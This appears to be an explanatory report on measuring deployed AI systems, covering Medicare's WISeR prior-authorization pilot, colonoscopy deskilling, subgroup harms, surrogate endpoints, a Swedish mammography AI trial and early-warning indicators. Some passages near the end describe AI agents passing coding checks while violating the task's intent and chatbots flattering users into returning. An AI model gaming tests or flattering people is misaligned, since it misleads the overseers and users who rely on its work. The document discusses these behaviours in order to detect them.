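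#### How Medicare pays for denials in its AI pilot

On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot brings prior authorization to selected services in traditional Medicare, where the government pays the bills. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. In its official notice, CMS (2025) cites private plans that had cut decision times, in some cases to almost nothing when the coverage rules were very clear. Faster approval benefits patients who qualify.

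Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies receive a share of the spending that their decisions avert. To calculate the payment for a denied request, CMS starts with the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness. The digital rights group EFF objects that this gives companies a financial reason to deny care.

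CMS has tried to counter that incentive:

- A licensed clinician must review every request before the company turns it down.
- The doctor can resubmit a request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
- The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of handling resubmissions.
- It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.
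- CMS audits decisions, and can cut payments or remove a company for poor performance.

Losing the payment strongly deters wrong denials only if people challenge them. Suppose a company earns $500 for each of 1,000 denials, and challenges are as rare and as successful as in Georgiou's data. People would challenge 70 denials and win 47, so the company would give back $23,500 and keep $476,500. If all 1,000 denials were wrong but people still challenged only 70, the company would keep $465,000 even if every challenge succeeded.

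Challenges may be more common in WISeR, because resubmitting is easy and some of the services are expensive. But a formal appeal is harder, because a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A clinic that won't risk an unpaid bill may cancel the treatment, and the patient never appears in the appeal figures. Human review may also catch fewer mistakes than expected, since EFF notes that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them.

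The audits therefore matter more than the appeals. To measure wrong denials, CMS would have to give independent clinicians a random sample of the requests that a company denied and nobody pursued, and pay those clinicians the same whatever they decide. The payment document provides for regular audits but specifies neither the number of cases nor a sample of this kind.

CMS also holds the patients' later claims, so it could check at little extra cost whether they received another treatment or were hospitalized. It would have to compare them with similar patients outside the pilot, because some denials prevent unnecessary treatment. The first year may provide few answers. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect at first because relatively few patients use the services involved and most of the spending is on one category, skin substitutes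 for wounds.

### Skills that fade while the AI is on

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. A doctor who comes to rely on the marks may get worse at spotting growths without them, and a clinic that tracks only AI-assisted procedures wouldn't notice the decline. This would matter whenever the AI was unavailable or missed something that the doctor would once have spotted.

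In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centers. They used the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate was 28.4% before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% after doctors began using it regularly. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

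The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods, so anything else that changed in between, such as the doctors' workload, could explain part of it.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

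| Procedures with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval puts the detection rate after AI at roughly 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths, but a loss of two to five points would fit both.

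Beginners may even learn from the AI's marks. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, though the study covered only six people. A hospital therefore can't assume it knows whether its staff are losing skill.

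To measure whether its doctors have become worse at finding polyps without AI, a hospital has to turn the AI off for some procedures and wait for enough results. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% requires about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period. A doctor who does 300 a year would need more than five years to complete both, so a hospital can check a group of doctors this way but hardly an individual. Patients may also be worse off while the AI is off, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps without it.

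A quicker test would be to show doctors recorded procedures with known polyps and count how many they spot without the AI. This would take an afternoon and put no patient at risk, but it wouldn't measure how well doctors steer the instrument. The hospital would also need results from before it introduced the AI, which it can't collect afterward.

### Small groups inside a good average

The Norwegian results also show how an average can mislead. Detection among the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after, but only two of them improved, while three declined and two stayed almost the same. The group's rate rose because doctors with high rates did a larger share of the later procedures. If each doctor had done the same share as before, the group's rate after AI would have been about 30%. Pedersen and colleagues' analysis accounts for who did each procedure, which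 is why they report no significant change, but a dashboard with one line for the whole group would show an improvement. Some doctors did so few procedures in the last phase that chance could explain their individual results.

An average can hide a much larger harm to a small group. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 claims, 500 of them submitted in a minority language. The office then installs a new version of the AI.

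| Correct decisions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 majority-language claims | 92% | 94% |
| 500 minority-language claims | 60% | 40% |
| All claims | 90.4% | 91.3% |

Overall accuracy rises by almost a point while service for the smaller group, already poor, gets worse. The office has measured correctness accurately, but it would still choose the version that gets most minority-language claims wrong.

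Checking a random sample of claims might not reveal the problem. A sample of 400 would contain about 20 minority-language claims, of which about 12 would be correct under the old version and 8 under the new one. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the office instead checked 200 minority-language claims for each version, it would find about 120 and 80 correct, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The main drawback is the extra checking, which grows with every group the office wants to examine. An office that compares 20 groups should also expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level.

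An overall measure can hide rare, serious errors as well as small groups of people. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a 2026 paper about an agent in commercial use, reports that severe failures followed a different trend from the agent's other behavior, so an overall index did not describe both. In the same deployment, changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement until the researchers corrected for those changes.

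Ontario plans to use facial recognition in an online system that confirms who is applying for a service. The province's auditors found that the supplier's test sample was too small and didn't reflect the diversity of Ontario's population, so the test might not reveal that some groups face more rejections or delays. Suppliers of the medical scribes had to describe how they controlled bias but did not have to supply test results, even though strong accents are an obvious source of transcription errors.

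*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, and 367 of them (46%) concerned fairness. Many of these compare outcomes or errors across groups, but few specify how large a gap is acceptable. Exact equality is rarely feasible, so practitioners use judgment or rules of thumb, such as selecting members of a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as members of the most advantaged one. An organization may also not know who belongs to which group. The benefits office records each applicant's language, but a company comparing accents or disabilities would have to ask its customers for information that some would rather not give.

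### Harm to people who never use the system

In September 2024, an AI transcription tool recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital where staff discussed patients' personal information, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The hospital had not approved the tool, and the person who had used it no longer worked there. The breach was reported to the province's privacy commissioner that December, according to the Auditor General of Ontario.

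The tool had worked by the usual measures, since it had recorded the meeting and delivered notes on time. A satisfaction survey would have gone to the tool's users, and the count of processed meetings would have gone up by one. The patients were not users, so the survey would not have reached them, and they couldn't have complained about a recording they didn't know existed.

Nobody was in a good position to measure the harm. The supplier's customer was the former employee, not the hospital, and the hospital had no reason to monitor a tool it had never adopted. Ontario's government departments have a similar gap in what they measure. One of their KPIs was the use of Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website they had approved. Between April and August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for 6% of staff's use of generative AI websites, and other popular services made up the rest.

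Other harms to third parties are harder to attribute. When an assistant tells someone they were right in a quarrel, the friend who never gets an apology doesn't know that software played a part. Even for users, researchers usually don't connect measurements to harms. Rismani and colleagues found no case among their 791 measures in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as its data or model, to a harm that users later experienced.

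To measure leaks like the hospital's, the hospital would first list every tool that joins its meetings, approved or not, and record who receives the notes. It could then count the recipients who have no role in the patient's care. To find less visible harms, an organization would have to ask the people affected, for instance by contacting a sample of the patients or relatives whom an AI-written message concerned. It would also need a way for people who aren't customers to complain. The transcription case is on record largely because Ontario has a health privacy law and a commissioner who receives reports of breaches, and no such law or commissioner exists for a friend who misses out on an apology.

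## When an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide the decisions that depend on them. A hospital may need years to find out whether its doctors are losing skill, and a school can't wait for its pupils' careers before it chooses a tutoring program. Both need something they can measure sooner. People call such a measure a leading indicator, but the term runs together three properties:

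- **Timing.** The measure moves early, before most of the harm occurs.
- **Prediction.** Cases that score well on the measure tend to end well.
- **Transmission.** When an intervention, such as a new bot or a new drug, improves the measure, the outcome improves too.

An early measure can predict a later outcome well even if raising the measure doesn't improve the outcome. Suppose half of a support bot's customers type "thanks" before they leave. The bot solved the problem for 90% of the customers who thanked it and 60% of those who didn't, or 75% overall. The company then programs the bot to ask for thanks, and 80% of customers give it. If the old percentages still held, the bot would now solve 84% of problems (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%). It still solves 75%, because asking for thanks doesn't help it solve problems.

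The thank-you rate was a decent alarm before the company interfered with it. If it had dropped from 50% to 30% after a routine software update, someone should have investigated. An alarm needs only timing and prediction, which is why a smoke detector is useful even though it has no effect on fires. But a company that uses a measure to choose between two versions of a bot also needs transmission. The rate of repeat contact within 48 hours is a good alarm for unsolved problems, unless the company lowers it by hiding the contact button.

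### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive. They use the term "surrogate endpoint" for an early measure that replaces the outcome of interest. Tumor size, for example, can stand in for survival.

The best-known failure of a surrogate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die than other survivors. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors were already prescribing them in the hope of saving lives. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months,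 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The likely reason is that the drugs can themselves cause dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart. CAST showed that these drugs' effect on heartbeats did not predict their effect on survival. It did not show that irregular beats are harmless, or that every way of suppressing them kills.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate would need to be safe. According to *Informed decision‐making*, he wanted a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome as well. His main criterion is that once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. In simplified form, with *W* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome:

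P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. The invented figures below, for groups of 1,000 patients, show what happens when the main criterion holds and when it fails.

| | No drug | Drug, criterion holds | Drug, criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with irregular beats | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Their death rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Patients without irregular beats | 200 | 800 | 800 |
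| Their death rate | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Total deaths | 44 | 26 | 76 |

A researcher who had only the heartbeat data would predict 26 deaths in both drug groups. The last column shows the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate do better, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A surrogate can mislead even without side effects if it shares a cause with the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out such shared causes. For example, a badly scarred heart may be prone to both irregular beats and sudden failure. A drug that suppresses the irregular beats would then leave the scar and the risk of failure unchanged.

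Few surrogates can be shown to meet the criterion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* says Prentice's criteria are important in concept but of limited use in practice. To check the main criterion, researchers need a long trial that recorded the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome, but they use surrogates to avoid running such trials.

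Regulators still accept some surrogates, such as blood pressure, because lowering blood pressure prevented strokes in many trials of different drugs. Those trials tested particular kinds of treatment, so they offer less assurance about a new drug that works in a different way.

### Combining several early measures

A single surrogate rarely captures everything an intervention does. Smaller classes, for instance, may raise children's later earnings partly through skills that tests don't measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term measures into one number, the long-term outcome to expect from someone with those short-term results:

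index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Here *S* is the list of short-term measures, *X* is the person's background before the intervention, and *Y* is the long-term outcome. Researchers estimate the index from older records that include the outcome. They then run a new experiment, calculate the average index in each group without waiting for the outcome, and take the difference as the estimated long-term effect.

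Suppose a company wants to know whether a new support bot will leave more problems solved after 90 days than the old one. In the first week, it records whether the customer confirmed the fix and whether they contacted support again. For simplicity, this example ignores customers' backgrounds.

| First week | Solved at 90 days, past records | Customers, old bot | Customers, new bot |
|---|---|---|---|
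| Confirmed, no repeat contact | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Confirmed, repeat contact | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Not confirmed, no repeat contact | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Not confirmed, repeat contact | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The average index is 66% for the old bot and 73% for the new one, so the company would expect a gain of 7 percentage points. That estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Apart from background that the company has recorded, nothing that affects customers' results also affects which bot they get. Random assignment takes care of this.
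- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's criterion applied to all the short-term measures together. Customers with the same first week must be equally likely to have a solved problem at 90 days, whichever bot they used.
- **Comparability.** The same first week must predict the same outcome in the experiment as it did in the older records.

Surrogacy fails if the new bot is better at convincing customers that a temporary fix is permanent. Suppose the problem is still solved at 90 days for only 70% of its customers in the top row, instead of 90%. The new bot's true rate is then 63%, 3 points lower than the old bot's, although the index predicted it would be 7 points higher.

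The first week's data can't show whether an early measure is a valid stand-in for a later outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't be tested from the data when the experiment lacks the later outcome and the older records don't show who received the treatment. An early measure can be an invalid stand-in if a hidden trait, such as motivation, affects both it and the later outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for such cases.

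Athey and colleagues tested the index on a case where the long-term outcome was already known. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to a job assistance program called GAIN or to a control group. Over the next nine years, GAIN raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data, built an index from records of 13,725 people in three other parts of California, and checked how soon it would have correctly estimated the nine-year effect.

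| Estimated effect over nine years, in points | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that the effect so far will last | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Actual effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With 18 months of data, the index's estimate was nearly right. The simple method's estimate was far too high because GAIN's effect was largest early and then faded. With three months of data, though, the index was further off than the simple method, and only someone with the full nine years of data could have known that 18 months was enough.

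Because the researchers had all the data, they could also test the assumptions. At 18 months, surrogacy passed but comparability failed. People in Riverside went on to have employment about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with the same early results, an error that happened to be small. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so the estimate depended mostly on that assumption. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would give each index the kind of record that blood pressure has.

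The method has also worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide which subscribers to the *Boston Globe* should get discounts. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing subscribers by their first few months' revenue alone did not do detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice.

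### The Bing ranking bug

An early measure can also point in the wrong direction when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because users had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more ads, which now looked relevant beside the bad results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug counted as a success by their goals.

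Kohavi and colleagues explain the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. A user who has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each makes 20 queries. If a bug worsens the results and the user needs 2.2 queries per session, the monthly total rises to 22. If the user then starts taking some searches elsewhere and has only 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6, which is lower than before the bug. Because the fall comes later, a short experiment can easily record only the rise.

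Microsoft made sessions per user a key measure in its Bing experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. It can't use the number of users, because an experiment's design fixes how many people see each version. A drop in queries per session is a good sign only if users complete their tasks, since people who give up also make fewer queries.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that supports the choice. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

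Sessions per user suits a search engine because people can usually tell whether they found what they were looking for, and they can easily switch to a competitor if they didn't. It would be a worse guide for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because flattery can bring people back as well as useful advice can.

#### How often short experiments get the direction wrong

The Bing bug may be famous because such cases are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the long-run measure itself.

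They named three areas where reversals are more common: changes to the quality of content, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook turned off several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

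The 95% figure is reassuring for a company that wants to know whether people will keep using its product. It is less reassuring about quiet failures, because the long-run measures in these studies are mostly usage and revenue. If a change kept people using a product that served them badly, the short and long experiments would agree, and neither would reveal the problem. Two months is also a short period for measuring long-run effects. Even with a 5% error rate, a large platform that ran 10,000 tests a year would make about 500 launch decisions that a longer test would have changed.

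A surrogate that has been validated once may later fail. One participant described a team that finds that activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it did, an example of Goodhart's law. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments like those used to create it, so an index built from tests of notifications could mislead a team that changes a ranking algorithm. They also agreed that a platform can't validate any surrogate without running at least some long experiments. These long experiments are a skewed sample, since teams usually stop a test early if the first results are terrible.

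### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The site's recorded injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. The rate, which did not include deaths, had improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus, although three people died at the site that year.

*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) explains the contrast by separating two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents, cause most injuries. Process safety hazards, which are escapes of toxic or flammable material, are rarer but can kill many people at once. A low injury rate therefore indicates little about the risk of an explosion. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by the number of working days staff lose to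 injury.

BP had a better measure and did not act on it. The refinery counted losses of containment, such as spills, and the count rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. But nobody's bonus depended on the count. For most of the workforce, cost cutting determined half of the bonus, and safety, measured by recordable injuries, determined a tenth. Senior managers' individual contracts also left out process safety.

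A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated BP's American refineries after the explosion and criticized the company for relying on lagging indicators. But the indicator the panel considered most important for BP to adopt was a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which are lagging indicators by the panel's own definition. Hopkins thinks the criticism confuses two problems. The injury rate misled BP because it measured the wrong hazard, and it would have misled BP even if it had arrived earlier.

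Hopkins found similar confusion in a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A plant can count three things about its alarms:

| What the plant counts | Example | Leading or lagging in the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work done | Alarm tests completed on time | Leading |
| Failures found by checking | Alarms that fail a test | Leading in one place, lagging in another |
| Failures in use | Alarms that fail when needed | Lagging |

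He concludes that a measure should show how well the safeguards are working and count events frequent enough to give a meaningful rate, and that its label hardly matters. An entire industry can track deaths, but one refinery may go years without any, so it has to count something more common, such as leaks. He advises starting with failures in use, because they are closest to the disaster, and moving back along the chain of events only as far as necessary to find events frequent enough to count.

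He is also wary of tying bonuses to counts of safety work, such as the number of people trained. A manager can raise that number by shortening the course without feeling guilty, but hiding an equipment failure takes some dishonesty.

Much of this carries over to AI systems that handle many cases quickly. If a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month, the first 50 wrongful denials it finds have already harmed 50 people, but the count is still an early warning for everyone who applies next month. Hopkins's advice is designed for rare outcomes, though, and helps less with slow ones. A tutoring program can reach thousands of pupils before any of them sits an exam, and having many exam results doesn't help if they all arrive a year later. The school then needs an early measure that predicts exam results, and that measure has the same problems as other surrogates.

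### A mammography trial that waited for the missed cancers

In a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, researchers published early measures while they waited for a later one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

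ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, reported in 2023. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025) gives the full counts of readings and detected cancers. The last row of the table comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026).

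| | With AI | Without AI | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | 2025 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 2025 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 2025 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 | 2026 |

The number of readings is a throughput metric. It depends on how many images the AI sends to a single radiologist, and it would have fallen by the same amount if the AI had picked the wrong images.

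Detection is closer to the purpose of screening, but it can mislead too. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a program that finds more of them looks better but exposes women to treatment they don't need. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a stricter test because they include cancers that screening missed. They also tend to be more aggressive, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains. Measuring them took another two years of follow-up.

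The researchers chose interval cancers as the trial's primary outcome in advance, so encouraging early figures could not substitute for that result. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the protocol required, but they did not establish a decrease, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%. ecancer's statement that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12% is therefore too strong.

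AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Either the AI caught them unusually early, as screening is meant to do, or some of them would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits early detection but doesn't prove it.

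Harmless cancers found at screening also raise the trial's figure for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, because each one counts as a success. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total. If all 65 had been harmless and found at screening, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9% and remove about half of its advantage.

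The next round of screening should help to answer this question. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer new ones among the same women next time, and if it mostly found harmless ones, the number should hardly change. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says studies of future rounds are still needed. Even those studies won't measure deaths from breast cancer, for which interval cancers are a surrogate.

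## Designing early warnings for a deployed system

Researchers in the Swedish trial had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A company with a support bot can check within weeks whether a refund arrived, so it can count many failures directly instead of predicting them. When it does have to predict, a warning sign is good enough if it appears early and is right often enough to justify a closer look, even if it doesn't meet Prentice's criterion.

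The table compares eight indicators. The times and costs are rough estimates for a system that closes 70,000 cases a month, as the hypothetical Bot A does.

| Indicator | What it catches | Time to a signal | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit of random closed cases | Unsolved cases, including silent ones | 3 weeks | About 64 hours | Auditors may share a blind spot |
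| Repeat contact within 7 or 30 days | Fixes that failed or did not last | 2 or 5 weeks | Almost nothing | Misses people who give up |
| Delayed survey | Problems that came back | 3 to 4 weeks | Customers' patience | Few people reply |
| Held-out group without the AI | Harm compared with the alternative | Months | Staff time | The AI may affect this group too |
| Planted test cases | Sudden faults in familiar tasks | Hours | Writing and updating cases | Developers may tune to them |
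| Review of random unappealed decisions | Wrong decisions nobody challenged | Weeks | Expert time | Experts may disagree |
| Staff reports | Failures nobody thought to measure | Hours to weeks | Someone to read them | Staff see only some cases |
| Approval up, audited correctness down | Flattery and false reassurance | As fast as the audit | Little beyond the audit | Useless without an independent measure |

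### Auditing Bot A

Bot A leaves 5% of its closed cases unsolved, or 3,500 a month. Suppose an update raises that share to 8%, or 5,600. Another 2,100 people a month then give up, but the containment rate stays the same and the survey score hardly changes. The company has to audit a random sample of closed cases to notice the increase.

The US standards agency gives a formula for the number of cases in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. For a one-sided test, which looks only for deterioration, it is

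*n* = [(*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the usual unsolved share and *p*₁ is the share the company wants to detect. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise to *p*₁. For Bot A,

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

With 385 cases, the company would expect about 19 unsolved ones at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and it should raise the alarm at 27 or more. The formula relies on a normal approximation, and NIST's correction for this would raise the sample to 416 cases.

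The formula also treats the 5% as known. If the company's only baseline is one earlier audit, chance affects both figures, and each audit needs about 835 cases. A company that audits regularly before an update can therefore detect a decline afterward by checking fewer cases.

Checking 385 cases at ten minutes each takes 64 hours. The company could draw the cases from the first week after the update, wait a week for refunds to arrive, and give two auditors a week to check the cases. It would have its answer on day 21, after about 1,500 extra people had given up.

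Detecting the problem from customer departures would take much longer. Suppose a tenth of the extra 2,100 people who give up each month leave three months later, and the company reviews its losses every quarter. If it updated the bot on January 1, the first figures to include those losses would cover April to June and arrive in July. By then about 12,600 extra people would have given up. A company that normally loses 20,000 customers a month would see 630 more departures that quarter, a rise of about 1% that a price change could easily hide.

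Checking a refund takes little judgment, but advice is harder to assess. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged an AI auditor's flags. The urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. In a mammography study, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Auditors should therefore judge each case before they learn what the AI or another auditor concluded.

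### Cheaper signals between audits

The company already has the data on repeat contact. At the return rates assumed earlier for the two bots, the update raises Bot A's monthly number of repeat contacts within a week from about 5,100 to 6,000, or by 19%. The count covers every closed case, so chance alone would hardly ever produce a rise this large, even in one week's cases. The company could see the rise two weeks after the update.

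A 30-day count also catches slower failures, such as a promised refund that never comes, but it includes more people who return with new problems. If 60% of those who gave up return within 30 days, along with 15% of everyone else, the total rises from about 12,100 to 13,000, an increase of only 8%. The seven-day count is therefore the better general alarm, while the 30-day count suits refunds and other promises whose failure takes longer to show.

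A survey two weeks after a case closes can reach people who gave up without complaining. It should ask whether the problem is still solved, not whether the customer liked the service. If people with unsolved problems answer half as often as others, a rise in the true unsolved share from 5% to 8% will appear as a rise from 2.6% to 4.2%. The survey understates the problem but still shows the increase, as long as both groups' response rates stay the same. Phoning a random sample of those who did not reply would help correct the underestimate.

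Planted test cases are requests with known answers that the company sends through the live system. They can run every hour, which helps catch sudden faults, but they can miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so a run of 100 tests would have had about a 45% chance of missing it. Running those 100 tests every hour would have triggered the bug about 19 times a day. Some of the affected tests would still have passed, because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

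Planted cases can also reveal cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable traps into coding tasks so that software can count how often an AI agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni argues that human inspectors and AI graders can both be unreliable at spotting such cheating. But a trap detects only the cheating it was built for, and a fixed set of tests gradually stops resembling what users ask for.

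Staff may notice failures that nobody thought to measure, as phone staff at the Commonwealth Bank did. Someone has to read their reports and record which ones proved right, so the company learns how much weight to give them. But customers who give up on Bot A never reach the staff. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, warn that feedback buttons and incident logs can be lagging indicators and prone to survivorship bias, which here means missing the people who have already left.

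### Unchallenged decisions and unserved customers

When few people appeal, a small random review can remove most of the uncertainty about how many decisions were wrong. Based on Archelle Georgiou's appeal figures, the share of insurance denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4.7% to 97.7%. Of every 1,000 denials, 930 were not appealed. If independent clinicians reviewed a random 200 of those and judged 60 wrong, the range would shrink to about 27% to 38%. At half an hour per case, the review would take 100 hours.

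The reviewers should see each request without the insurer's decision, and the sample should include approvals. The insurer Kerr described never heard from the customers it overpaid, and a patient approved for a useless procedure is just as unlikely to complain.

A held-out group is a random share of customers whom the company serves without the AI. It helps separate the AI's effects from everything else that changes. If a payment provider fails and refunds stop, unsolved cases will rise in both groups, and the company will know not to blame the AI. If they rise only among the customers the AI serves, the AI is the likely cause.

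To detect a difference between 5% and 8% in this comparison, the company would have to audit about 835 cases in each group. It may also have to keep the held-out group for a long time, since Facebook's experiment without some of its quality rules showed lower activity only after two years. The AI can affect the held-out customers as well, for example if staff who now handle mostly difficult cases lose practice with routine ones.

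### When approval and correctness part

Approval usually rises when answers improve. If approval rises while audited correctness falls, the system may be pleasing users in ways that harm them. Either change might be too small to cause concern on its own, so the company needs an alarm that triggers when both occur together.

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of results is, given how the measures normally move together. For two measures that stand *x* and *y* standard deviations above their averages and have a correlation of *r*, the squared distance is

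*D*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²)

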